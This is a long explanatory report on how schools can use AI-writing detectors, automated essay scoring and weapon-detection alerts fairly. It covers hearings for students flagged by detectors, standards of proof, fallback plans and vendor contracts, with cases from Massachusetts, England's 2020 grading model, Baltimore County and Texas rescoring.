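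A teacher's suspicion is a reason to look for evidence, but it is weak evidence itself. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have rated the AI one as more suspicious about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating.

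#### Why a second detector adds little

Ailsa Ostovitz asked her teacher to try a different detector, which in principle could have helped. If two detectors each wrongly flag 2 percent of honest essays and their errors are independent, both will flag only 1 in 2,500 honest essays. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between the errors of two differently designed detectors on human-written web pages. But two products from the same company made errors too similar to count as independent checks.

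AI has written or changed at least part of most disputed essays. If a chatbot has polished a student's own draft, two detectors may both flag it, and the second flag gives the teacher no more evidence about whose ideas are in the essay. If the detectors disagree, the teacher still does not know which is right. Karr and colleagues found only moderate agreement between Pangram and GPTZero. Trying detectors until one flags the essay makes a false accusation more likely. If three independent detectors each wrongly flag 2 percent of honest essays, the chance that at least one flags a given honest essay is 5.9 percent. Spending half an hour reviewing the student's drafts is a better use of the teacher's time.

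### A fair hearing for a 15-year-old

Suppose an AI detector flags a tenth-grader named Lena's 900-word essay on *Frankenstein*. Her teacher, Mr. Ward, opens the version history and sees that 600 words appeared at once on Sunday night. The next day he asks her privately how she wrote the essay, and she says she wrote most of it on her phone at her brother's hockey practice. He still has doubts, so he refers the case to the assistant principal and leaves her grade alone until the case is decided.

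The school then sends Lena and her parents a letter with the rule she may have broken, the help the assignment allowed, the full detector report, the flagged passages and the version history. The school invites her to bring anything that shows how she worked, but does not demand her phone or search history. It should not treat a lack of drafts as proof against her, because many students write over their only copy.

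The hearing is held within a week, while the student can still remember how she did the work. It lasts no more than 30 minutes, and she brings her mother. A student who struggles to speak under pressure should be able to answer in writing, and one who is learning English should have an interpreter.

Ms. Shah, an English teacher who doesn't teach Lena, decides the appeal. She reads the essay and any drafts before the detector report, as Ms. Hale did with the math test. She asks Lena about her choices, such as why she began with Walton's letters and what she cut. She doesn't quiz Lena on vocabulary, since many people can use a word correctly but can't define it on demand.

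Lena's phone has two earlier versions of the pasted text, with the same argument in clumsier sentences. She explains that she dropped a paragraph about Victor's mother because it repeated the introduction. She also says that Grammarly, a writing assistant, rewrote several sentences. The assignment sheet allowed spell-checkers and didn't mention rewriting. Ms. Shah decides that Lena wrote the essay and did not break a clear rule. The school removes the flag from Lena's file, and Mr. Ward marks the original and adds a line about rewriting tools to his next assignment. If Ms. Shah had decided against her, Lena could have appealed to the independent panel.

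#### The standard of proof

Many institutions use the *preponderance of the evidence* standard, which requires evidence that misconduct is more likely than not. One institution quoted in the ABA Journal article *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* uses this standard and tells instructors that a detector result alone cannot meet it.

That extra requirement matters because the probability that a flagged essay is AI-written depends on how many other students used AI. In the example of 1,000 essays, that probability is 82 percent if 100 essays are AI-written, but only 45 percent if 20 are. A school relying on the flag alone could therefore find Lena responsible in the first case and not in the second.

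Suppose the probability that AI wrote Lena's essay starts at 45 percent, and that nine in ten honest students can explain their essays well, compared with three in ten who used AI. The probability falls to 21 percent if Lena explains hers well and rises to 85 percent if she can't. An 85 percent probability easily meets the preponderance standard, but about one in seven students found responsible on such evidence would be innocent.

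A school should require stronger evidence before it penalizes a student or adds an entry to their record. *Clear and convincing* evidence, which means that misconduct is highly probable, is a reasonable standard for a 15-year-old. At least one piece of that evidence should be about how the student wrote the essay. A lower standard is fine for asking a student to talk through an essay. It might also be enough for requiring a rewrite, but only if the new mark can't lower the student's grade.

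### Lawsuits and complaints

A sophomore in Palo Alto, California, got a lower grade because he had to rewrite an essay, according to his family's lawsuit. Turnitin flagged 76 percent of the essay on *The Crucible* that he submitted in fall 2025, and his teacher had him write it again in class, where he got a D. The Almanac, a local news outlet, reports that the family offered nearly 1,200 pages of evidence, including drafts and notes, and access to the document's revision history. The teacher understood that he had admitted using Grammarly to look for synonyms, which his father denied.

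The family sued on May 5, 2026, according to Verde Magazine, a student publication at the school. They alleged discrimination, retaliation and a lack of due process. Cartwright reports in *Family drops lawsuit that disputed PAUSD's claims their son cheated* that they dropped the case on September 2, after the student had moved to another school. No judge decided whether he had used AI or whether the school had treated him fairly, and most of the published facts come from the family's side.

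The in-class rewrite could not have settled the matter either way, because it tested how well he wrote under time pressure, and many students would write worse that way than at home. The amount of evidence was also a problem, since reading 1,200 pages at a minute each takes 20 hours. A school should instead ask for three or four items, such as the version history and the earliest draft. Palo Alto's guidelines left teachers to set their own consequences, and The Almanac reports that the district had no overall AI policy.

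A student in Hingham, Massachusetts, said he had used AI for research and an outline on a history project. *Parents Sue After School Disciplined Student for AI Use* (Langreo, 2024) reports that the school gave him detention and a lower grade and kept him out of the National Honor Society. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that he received a zero, was allowed to start again and got a D. His parents did not deny that he had used AI, but argued that the school had no rule against it.

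In November 2024, a federal magistrate judge refused to order the school to change the student's grade or clear his record while the case continued. Besides the detector result, the teacher had the revision history, which showed that the student had pasted in large blocks of text and spent about 52 minutes in the document, while most classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The project also cited books that do not exist. The judge thought the school could reasonably conclude that the student had passed off AI text as his own. The ruling gives schools some support for using version history and false references as evidence, but little for relying on a detector alone.

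A detector was much more important in a university case, *Newby v. Adelphi University*. Turnitin gave a New York undergraduate's essay an AI score of 100 percent. The university found that he had broken its integrity code, and he lost his internal appeal. According to the law firm Steptoe, he then sued under Article 78 and won. Article 78 is a New York procedure for challenging decisions that are arbitrary or that break an institution's own rules. The court found no rational basis for the university's decision and ordered it to clear his record. A private school in New York could face a similar claim, although judges everywhere defer to educators on most grades.

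Australian Catholic University used Turnitin's AI detector until March 2025. In October 2025, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them involving AI. It dismissed about a quarter of all the cases after investigating. The university withheld some students' results for months, and investigators asked some students for their internet search histories. The university disputed the figures and said it dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence.

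In England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator published summaries of several AI complaints in July 2025, only some of which it had upheld. It reviews whether the university followed a fair procedure, considered the student's evidence and gave reasons, but it does not decide whether AI wrote an essay. Its guidance puts the burden of proof on the university and accepts the balance of probabilities (the British term for preponderance of the evidence) as the normal standard. Deciding whether work is a student's own can involve academic judgement, but the Adjudicator expects evidence to support it. A school could adopt the same rules before it receives a complaint.

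### Keeping or dropping the detector

The best argument for keeping a detector is that teachers will suspect students anyway, and a flag that leads to a conversation is fairer than a teacher silently marking a student down. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied did not screen essays with detection software, yet applicants who submitted AI-written essays had a lower chance of admission than similar applicants who did not. In the experiment, officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. Nobody told those applicants about the suspicion or gave them a chance to answer it.

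Students who do their own work also lose out when a classmate gets a better grade for a chatbot's essay. In an interview for Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*, Jabarian says he thinks schools can use detectors responsibly to protect academic integrity. He and Imas suggest that a school choose the highest false-positive rate it will accept, such as 0.5 percent, and then adjust the detector's cutoff to stay below it. In their tests, only Pangram met that limit and still caught AI text reliably.

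The case for dropping detectors is partly about who gets accused. Karr and colleagues think a score should never be the only evidence of misconduct, because detectors flag so many honest writers who had AI edit their drafts and miss so many people who use humanizers to disguise AI text. Accusations do harm even when the school later withdraws them. In a 2023 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley, 10 percent of US teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI on an assignment, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey cannot show how many of these reports were true or how many accusations began with a detector.

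At 15 minutes each, conversations about the 98 flags in the first example would take 24.5 hours and cost about $1,100 at $45 an hour. In the second example, the 36 conversations would take nine hours, and about 20 of them would be with students who had done nothing wrong.

A school that can't find those hours should drop the detector, because its teachers will end up acting on the score alone. Schools can also have students write important essays in class, where a teacher can watch, and use homework for practice. This is harder for universities with large lecture courses, but for most classes of 15-year-olds it is probably better than running a detector.

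If a district still wants to use an AI detector for take-home work, it should test a single product on 1,000 essays its own students wrote before November 2022, with the names removed and a contract that protects the data. If the detector flags more than five of the essays, the district should not use it. The district should check the results for English learners separately, since a low overall rate of false flags can hide a high rate for a small group. Teachers should also discuss essays with a few students whose work was not flagged, so that teachers learn how honest students explain their work and students no longer take being called in as a sign of suspicion.

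## Fallback when a system fails

Lena knew that a detector had flagged her essay, so she could respond with her drafts. A nine-year-old who gets a 0 from a faulty scoring program will probably believe it, and the parents may too. When one fault affects hundreds of students, most will never appeal, so the school has to use its fallback.

### The Massachusetts essays

In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' scores on the state test did not match their essays. The teacher told the principal and district leaders, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. On the third-grade English test,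 which is worth 44 points, that mistake would lower a student's score by nearly 14 percent of the total points.

After the state education department (DESE) learned of the problem, its testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays. DESE also had the score distributions of randomly chosen batches rechecked. It said the problem affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, across 145 districts, and that it had resolved the issue in early August. It described this as one or two students per district, but the totals average almost ten essays per district. DESE's figure is either wrong or refers to something smaller, such as a school.

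The state already had people checking the program. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a program scores every essay in grades 3 to 8 first, and people also score 10 percent of them. In grade 10, a person also scores every essay. If the 1,400 errors were all in the lower grades and fell at random, people would have scored about 140 of those essays. The reason this did not expose the fault isn't public, but the state may have looked mainly at averages. Among 75,000 double-scored essays, 140 scores that were each three points too low would move the average by less than 0.006 points. Requiring someone to investigate every gap of three points or more between the program's score and the person's would be much more likely to catch them.

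The teacher could catch the error because schools saw results early. Massachusetts DESE's *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (2025), a June training presentation, told schools they would get scores for each question and about half of the essays in grades 3 to 8. It also listed essays under "hand-scored items," so a teacher could have thought a person had given the 0.

The formal period for reporting errors came later. Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) gives the dates as August 6 to 11, although Crocker-Roberge told Boston.com that the period included mid-July. The scheduled dates included four weekdays, all during summer vacation, and the state would not accept late reports. If the district had first seen the scores on August 6, one person working eight hours each weekday, at five minutes per essay, could have read fewer than 400 essays before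 the period closed.

Without any preview, families would have received the wrong scores in the fall. One parent might have questioned a 0 and had it corrected, but the rest of the 1,400 scores would probably have stayed wrong unless another check caught them. Even with the preview, teachers could see only about half of the essays, and so roughly 700 of the wrong scores. If each of those had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being noticed, the chance that teachers would notice at least one was about 50 percent. The preview is worth keeping, but a state shouldn't rely on it as its main check.

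Massachusetts confirmed the numbers after a local television station, NBC10, reported the error. In 2026, the state again gave schools from August 5 to August 10 to report mistakes. Massachusetts DESE's *Student Assessment Updates* show that its new family portal opened on August 14, too late for parents to use it to report mistakes by the deadline.

### A fallback plan

Suppose a district uses a program to score 2,000 essays, and students who score at least a 4 can take honors English. A teacher then finds an excellent essay that the program scored 1. The district could deal with the problem within a week.

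| When | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | Read ten more two-page essays. Four have scores at least two points too low. | Two English teachers |
| Monday noon | Stop using the program's scores. | Assessment director |
| Monday afternoon | Put the honors English list on hold. | Counselors |
| Tuesday | Tell families and staff what has happened and when they will hear more. | Principals |
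| Tuesday and Wednesday | Score all 600 two-page essays by hand. | Eight trained teachers |
| Thursday | Read 300 of the 1,400 shorter essays to look for other faults. | The same teachers |
| Friday | Replace the wrong scores, redo the honors list and write to the affected families. | Assessment director and counselors |

The hand scoring takes 75 hours and costs $3,375 at $45 an hour. The district can do it because it has already trained teachers to mark by hand for families who opt out. If the district has let those skills lapse, it will find a fallback much harder to arrange.

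#### Deciding to stop

The district should write down in advance what will trigger a check of a system, because the people who chose it can always find a reason to wait for more evidence. The district should check the system the same day if nobody can explain a serious error, if three appeals in a week have the same cause, or if the vendor reports a fault.

Comparing results with an earlier year or a trial run can catch large faults. In 2004, Connecticut's education department noticed that its test results did not match an earlier pilot. Archer (2004), in *Connecticut Tests Delayed By Scoring Glitches*, reports that the testing company had to rescore written answers from about 120,000 students. A comparison like this would probably have missed the Massachusetts error, which affected only about 1 in 540 essays.

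Either of the two people the district has named should be able to stop the system for up to two days on weak evidence, since a short delay does little harm. A longer stop should require the superintendent's approval. A district cannot switch off a state's scoring program, but it can usually stop using the scores. In July, for instance, a Massachusetts district could have left the scores out of its fall placements until the state had investigated.

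#### Freezing the effects

The hold should cover every student whose score might be wrong, including those who haven't complained. For the honors class, that means all 2,000 students until the teachers know which essays are affected. If the district has already offered places, it should honor those offers, because withdrawing them would harm students who did nothing wrong. It should also add seats for anyone the fault kept out.

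Corrections can come after the deadline, as they did in Mississippi. In 2024, the state found that its testing company, the Northwest Evaluation Association, had misscored thousands of spring tests. Our Tupelo's *Vendor scored thousands of state tests incorrectly, MDE finds* reports that some students had in fact met the graduation requirements and graduated in the summer. The state ended the contract, but those students had already spent weeks thinking they had failed.

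#### Finding everyone

The district should find every essay the fault could have affected, which here means every essay longer than one page that went through the faulty version of the program. Teachers should then check a sample of the 1,400 shorter essays, which the district believes are fine. If they read 300 and find no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of the shorter essays, or 14, are wrong.

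Someone must also check that the search for errors covered every file. After the College Board found that 4,000 students had received wrong scores on the October 2005 SAT, its contractor admitted that it had never rechecked 27,000 of the 495,000 tests. *College Board Finds More SAT-Score Errors; Vows Policy Changes* (Honawar, 2006) reports that those tests contained another 375 scores that were too low. Comparing the number of tests rechecked with the number taken would have exposed the gap.

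#### Telling people and correcting records

The school should tell families about the error before a television station does. A short notice on Tuesday can say that the program misread some essays, teachers are rescoring them, and nobody needs to appeal. On Friday, each affected family should get the old score, the new score and any change in what the student can study. The district should also contact anyone outside it who received a wrong score, such as a summer program or another school.

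As with a single appeal, the corrections must go into every record that used the old scores, but when a system fails they may also change results for whole schools. The Texas Tribune reports that ratings rose for nine campuses and five districts when Texas rescored some short typed answers on its state test. The state's automated essay scorer had not marked those answers.

The district can start using the program again once the vendor has fixed it and its scores on the 600 two-page essays are close enough to the teachers'. The district should also test it on 100 of the shorter essays, in case the repair broke something else.

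### What the contract must require

The district can search by cause only if it knows which version of the program scored each essay, so it needs to settle these terms before it signs the contract.

| Term | Suggested wording | Use in the essay case |
|---|---|---|
| Fault notice | Within 24 hours of suspecting a fault, even before the vendor knows the cause | The district can put the honors list on hold |
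| Affected cases | A full list within three days | Teachers know which essays to read first |
| Exportable data | All inputs, outputs and dates each week, in a format that opens without the vendor's software | The district can do its own search |
| Version log | The version number on every result, with a dated description of each change | Staff can tell when the fault began |
| Updates | No changes during a scoring period without the district's consent | All 2,000 students get the same program |
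| Suspension and cost | The district can stop at any time without penalty, and the vendor pays to correct its own errors | The vendor owes the $3,375 |

Vendors can label a notice "suspected" if they worry that a 24-hour limit will produce false alarms, and the district can decide whether to wait. A small district may have little power to negotiate, so it may do better to buy through a state or regional contract that already includes these terms. It should also open one of the weekly exports before the first test, because a file of unexplained codes would be no use in an emergency.

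In *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review, 2026), Biranchi Poudyal, a doctoral researcher at Charles Darwin University in Australia, argues that a university should approve an AI tool again whenever an update changes its educational purpose, its influence on assessment or the arrangements for human oversight. Poudyal gives the hypothetical example of a tool approved to draft feedback. After an update, it also proposes grades, which a lecturer confirms with a click. The same argument applies to schools. A contract could require the vendor to leave such features switched off until the district approves them.

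### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools, England used a fallback for the entire country and had to replace it within days. In March 2020, the government cancelled the summer exams, including A-levels, which most students take at 18 and universities use to decide admissions. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students in each subject.

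Teachers predicted generous grades, and almost all of those Ofqual interviewed described predicting how students would do on a good day. Ofqual therefore used a statistical model to bring grades into line with previous years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, an interim report from August 2020, explains how the model worked.

For each school, subject and grade, the model calculated the share of students who should get at least that grade:

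*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here, *c* is the share of the school's recent students who reached the grade, and *p* is the share the model predicted would have reached it with typical progress from their earlier exam results. The same prediction for this year's students is *q*. The term *r* reduces the adjustment when some students' earlier results are missing.

Ofqual gives the example of a school with 35 students in one subject. In previous years, 42.7 percent of its students got a B or better. This year's group had stronger earlier results, so the prediction rose from 38.3 to 43.7 percent. With *r* at 0.89, the model calculated 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5 percent, which rounds to 17 students. The 17 students whom teachers had ranked highest therefore got a B or better. The 18th got a C, even if the teachers had given that student a B, and the 35th got a U, a fail. A final national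 adjustment could still change the grades of students close to a boundary.

A student's earlier results affected the prediction for the group, but only the teachers' ranking determined that student's place in it. A brilliant student at a school that had never had an A* could be ranked first and still get an A.

#### Why small classes were different

A school's past results are a poor guide to how a class of four will do, so Ofqual's model relied on them less when numbers were small. Ofqual measured class size with an average that stays low if either this year's class or the combined group from past years is small: *h* = 1 ÷ (0.5/*n*₁ + 0.5/*n*₂), where *n*₁ is the number of students this year and *n*₂ the number in the past years. When *h* was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. From 5 to 15, the model combined the teachers' grades with the school's past results. Above 15, it used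 the past results and the teachers' ranking of students, but not the teachers' grades.

For 8 students this year and 24 in past years, *h* is 12, so the teachers' grades would count for (15 − 12) ÷ (15 − 5), or 30 percent, of the calculation.

Using teachers' grades for small groups made statistical sense, but it meant that small classes benefited more from teachers' generosity. About 72 percent of schools and colleges entering students for Latin had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades, compared with 9 percent in mathematics. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges. Ofqual could have kept the national totals level by making large classes' grades stricter, but it decided that those students should not lose out because of other schools' generosity.

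#### Why appeals could not fix it

The model lowered about 281,000 (39.1 percent) of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had submitted. It raised 2.2 percent and left the rest unchanged. Of the lowered grades, about 25,000 fell by two grades or more.

Students could not appeal the model's grades themselves. A school could appeal for them if the exam board had used the wrong data, or if the school could show that its past results were a poor guide to that year's students. Students could also take exams in the autumn, after most university courses had started. Just before results day, the government promised to let schools use mock-exam results in appeals. Ofqual published rules for this on August 15 and withdrew them the same day.

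Reviewing 281,000 grades at 40 minutes each would have taken about 187,000 hours, and universities were already allocating places. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that Article 22 of the GDPR might entitle a student to a new decision involving a person at the exam board, though it was debatable whether the original decision was solely automated. Even if students had this right, the reviewer would have had no exam to read and little evidence beyond what the school provided.

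The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review of the grading in all four UK nations, found that people had done little to check individual results before release. The exam regulators had expected appeals to deal with any problems. The Office thought they should have foreseen public concern about students graded far below their teachers' predictions and examined those cases beforehand.

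Ofqual had evidence for the model. More than 96 percent of final A-level grades were within one grade of the teacher's, and Ofqual's analysis found no sign that the process had introduced bias against particular groups. But a student can lose a university place over one grade. Many people also believed that the model had penalized poorer students, although the regulators' analyses had found that gaps between groups did not widen. The Office considered this belief a key cause of the anger.

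Results came out on August 13, and the government dropped the model's grades on August 17. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review*, the regulators had to abandon their algorithms because of "significant inconsistencies" in the results. The switch took only four days because schools had already submitted a grade for every student. If Ofqual had collected only the rankings, it would have had no other grades to use.

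#### The second unfairness

Students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's, as FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains. The final results were therefore at least as high as the teachers' grades in the last row.

| A-level grades in England | A* | A or above | B or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 exams | 7.7% | 25.2% | 51.1% |
| 2020, from the model | 8.9% | 27.6% | 53.8% |
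| 2020, from teachers | 13.9% | 37.7% | 64.9% |

Suppose two schools each have 20 history students whose work is equally good, and in a normal year five at each would get an A. One school submits five As. The other gives three more students the benefit of the doubt and submits eight. Under the teachers' grades, those three get an A because of where they went to school. Three equally good students at the stricter school get a B, as did similar students who took the exams in 2019.

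The fallback was still probably the right choice by August 17, since the alternative was to leave hundreds of thousands of students with grades that few people trusted. It would have been fairer if teachers had worked to the same standard. Ofqual couldn't arrange that in the spring of 2020, but a school district usually can. Each year, it can have teachers score the same 20 essays and discuss any they disagree on. Then, if the scoring program fails, a 4 at one school will mean much the same as a 4 at another.

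### One day without the computers

An outage can destroy the records a school needs for its fallback. A 2020 ransomware attack on Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland wiped crucial data and affected thousands of students, employees and retirees, according to Center Maryland's *Baltimore County schools system wasn’t fully prepared for costly 2020 cyberattack* (2023). The state's inspector general for education found that the district had not followed state auditors' advice to move its servers to a more secure cloud system.

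Suppose a middle school's student-record system fails on the morning of a district reading test. The assistant principal unlocks a cabinet and hands out class lists that the office printed on Friday.

Teachers mark attendance on paper and send the lists to the office by 8:30. Thirty students are missing, so two staff members phone their families and finish by 9:00, at two minutes a call. Late students sign in at the front desk so the office can cross them off. Nobody should enter a blanket absence when the system comes back, because an early-warning program could count it as 600 absences. The office enters the actual absences the next day. If about 30 students miss each of six periods, that is 180 entries, which take 45 minutes at 15 seconds each.

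If a 60-minute online test starts at 9:00 and the platform freezes at 9:35, teachers write down the time and keep the room quiet. If the platform has not recovered by 9:50, the test coordinator hands out paper copies of the same test, and students continue from the question they had reached. Most have 25 minutes left. Students who get time and a half have 55, because they get 90 minutes in total. If the platform has lost their earlier answers, the school should offer them a different version on another day. For a state test, the coordinator should call the state's help line before changing anything, since an improvised fix could invalidate the scores.

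The school must still provide students' accommodations when the testing software is down. Forty students have testing accommodations in their special-education or 504 plans. Of these, 28 need only extra time, nine normally have the computer read the questions aloud, two need large print and one dictates answers. Three adults can each read to three students, and a fourth can write for the student who dictates. The large-print copies should already be in the cabinet. If only two adults are free, the students they can't help should take the test another day.

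The list of accommodations is normally stored in the system that has failed, so the office should print it every Friday and lock it up with the class lists. The district should also keep a nightly copy of the records somewhere an attack on its own network cannot reach. Each school should practice for one morning a year with the systems switched off, ideally with a substitute who does not already know where the printed lists are kept.

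### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

An appeal could not have helped the student whom police handcuffed at Kenwood High School in October 2025, also in Baltimore County. Everything that mattered happened in 19 minutes. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert, the district's weapon-detection software, sends an alert |
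| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police department employee review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The student had been eating chips with friends after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that officers also pointed guns at him and searched him.

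People checked the alert within two minutes and got it right, but the principal initially missed the text message cancelling it. The principal had opened a link in the first message to watch the video and was enlarging the image. According to the inspector general's report, described by The Baltimore Banner, the principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

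Ten people in the police department received the alert, and a department employee helped cancel it. By 7:23, the alert had been cancelled for 17 minutes, but the published timeline doesn't show anyone telling the school's officer, the precinct or the officers on their way that reviewers had found no gun.

The district had intended principals to receive alerts for information only, while the central safety office decided whether to call the police. That is a lot to expect of a principal looking at what seems to be a student with a gun. The principal did try to contact safety staff. The district told investigators that it had trained principals before turning the system on, but it provided no attendance logs, and the inspector general could not verify the training.

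The inspector general recommended training twice a year, a review of how many people receive alerts, and use of the Omnilert app instead of text messages. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025. More training should help, but the messages also need to change. A cancellation should replace the original image on the phone, with "CANCELLED: NO GUN" across the screen, so that a principal looking at the old picture would see that the alert had been cancelled.

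The district could also hold back the principal's alert until reviewers confirm it or two minutes pass without an answer. This would spare principals many false alarms, since fewer than 1 percent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 have required a call to the police. In a real attack, however, it could delay the principal's alert by up to two minutes, which is a serious drawback. If the district will not accept that delay, it should keep sending principals the alert at once, marked "under review," with a direct number for the safety office.

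News of a cancelled alert has to reach the police without depending on the principal. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the district loses control over alert notifications once police become involved. The safety office should therefore phone the police dispatcher whenever it cancels an alert, and a dispatcher who gets a call about a gun at a school should phone the safety office while officers are on their way. Officers may still need to go, because the caller could have seen a real weapon that the cameras missed, but they would know that reviewers had found no gun in the image.

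The district can test this in an ordinary drill by sending a practice alert, cancelling it and timing how long each recipient takes to confirm the cancellation. If 14 of 15 people confirm within a minute, staff should find out why the fifteenth did not.

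## Giving every family the same access to review

An ordinary appeal starts only if somebody asks for it, so a district could handle appeals well and still correct mistakes mainly for children whose parents or teachers know how to complain. When a system fails for everyone, though, a school can correct every affected record without waiting to hear from families.

The best evidence of how this happens comes from Texas, where schools asked the state in 2026 to have people rescore written answers on more than 64,000 reading tests. All of those requests came from about a fifth of the state's districts and charter networks.

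### How Texas scores its essays

Texas students take a state reading test every year from grade 3 to grade 8, and English tests in high school, as part of the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Each test includes an essay and some shorter written answers. Since December 2023, the state has scored the essays and shorter answers with what it calls a hybrid system. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes this system.

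A program first scores every answer written in English and calculates how likely each score is to match a person's. People then score at least a quarter of the answers. They get the ones where a match is less likely, which often fall between two scores, and unusual ones, such as answers whose vocabulary barely overlaps with the program's training examples. If a person scores an answer, that score counts. People score everything on the Spanish-language tests.

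A few points can decide whether a student passes. The Texas Education Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that three cutoffs divide students into four performance levels, the lowest of which is failing. Students who fail must get extra instruction, and high-school students generally have to pass both English tests to graduate.

Parents can see their child's answers to the spring tests online, so they could notice a strange score. But they cannot ask the state for a rescore themselves and have to go through the district, whose testing staff can submit a request. According to the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*, the district must include a purchase order number, and the state charges it $50 if the score does not improve. A person does the rescoring, and the score cannot go down.

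Some people did not know they could ask for a review. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from a regional education service center, lists as a misconception the belief that nobody can dispute the program's scores.

### What the rescoring figures show

Texas received 2,758 requests to rescore written answers on reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026 (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025.

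Fewer than 21 percent of the requests (13,300 divided by 64,489) may have succeeded, because the state also rescored some essays automatically in 2026 and it is unclear whether the 13,300 include those.

District figures are easier to interpret, because each district knows what it sent.

| District | Year | Sent for rescoring | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2024 | More than 4,600 answers | 43% |
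| Dallas | 2025 | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| Dallas | 2026 | More than 5,100 tests | 34% |
| Arlington | 2025 | 4,370 tests | 25% in grades 3–8 and 16% in high school, in early results |
| Alpine | 2025 | 79 tests | 37% |

The News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives the 2024 and 2025 figures for Dallas and the figure for Alpine, a small district in West Texas. The Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* gives the figures for Arlington. Dallas counted more answers in 2024 than the state counted requests for all its spring reading tests, so the two were probably counting different things.

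This does not mean that a third of Texas essays have the wrong score. Districts pay for unsuccessful requests, so they pick tests that look wrong. Because a review cannot lower a score, ordinary disagreement between markers will also raise some scores that were already right.

The state cites a much smaller number. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that more than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in 2026 and that rescoring changed less than 0.5 percent of their written answers. That figure isn't an error rate either, because it counts unrescored answers as correct. Districts requested rescoring for only about 2 percent of the students who took the tests, so the true rate of wrong scores could be well above 0.5 percent. Neither figure includes scores that were too high.

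People, not the program, had given 42 percent of the scores that the state later raised. If people scored exactly a quarter of all answers, an answer scored by a person was more than twice as likely to have its score raised as one scored by the program. This does not show that people are worse at scoring, because they get the difficult answers and districts may choose their requests differently for the two groups.

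A Texas court dealt with the same problem in July 2025, when it ruled against school districts that had sued over the test. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the program and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right, and he is correct when the scores differ by one point.

The third-grade results are harder to explain that way. Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85 percent came back with higher scores. In nearly 40 percent of cases, the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Across the state, scores rose on about 70 percent of the third-grade tests submitted. Ordinary disagreement between markers should not produce so many large changes in one direction, even among tests chosen because their scores looked wrong. Something may have gone wrong with third-grade scoring that year, and if so, it probably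 affected children in districts that didn't request rescoring. Rescoring a random sample of third-grade essays from those districts could have settled the question.

### Who asks for a review

More than 250 of Texas's about 1,200 districts and charter networks requested rescoring in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarizes Menchaca's report. Nearly 90 percent of those that asked had at least one score raised.

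Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth in requests to superintendents telling one another about the process. Rachel White, who studies education policy at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks teachers who read their students' essays increasingly disagree with the scores. Both may be right, but the figures fit Matney's explanation slightly better. Requests tripled from 2025 to 2026 while the number of scores raised only doubled, as one would expect if more districts were requesting reviews without strong reason to think the scores were wrong.

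In either case, a student's chance of a rescore depends heavily on the superintendent. If the state waived its fee for every score that rose, Dallas would have paid about $176,000 for its unsuccessful requests in 2025. Arlington would have paid roughly $164,000 to $184,000, less than the $200,000 or more that a television station reported. *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, from ATPE, an association of Texas educators, points out that many districts are already running deficits.

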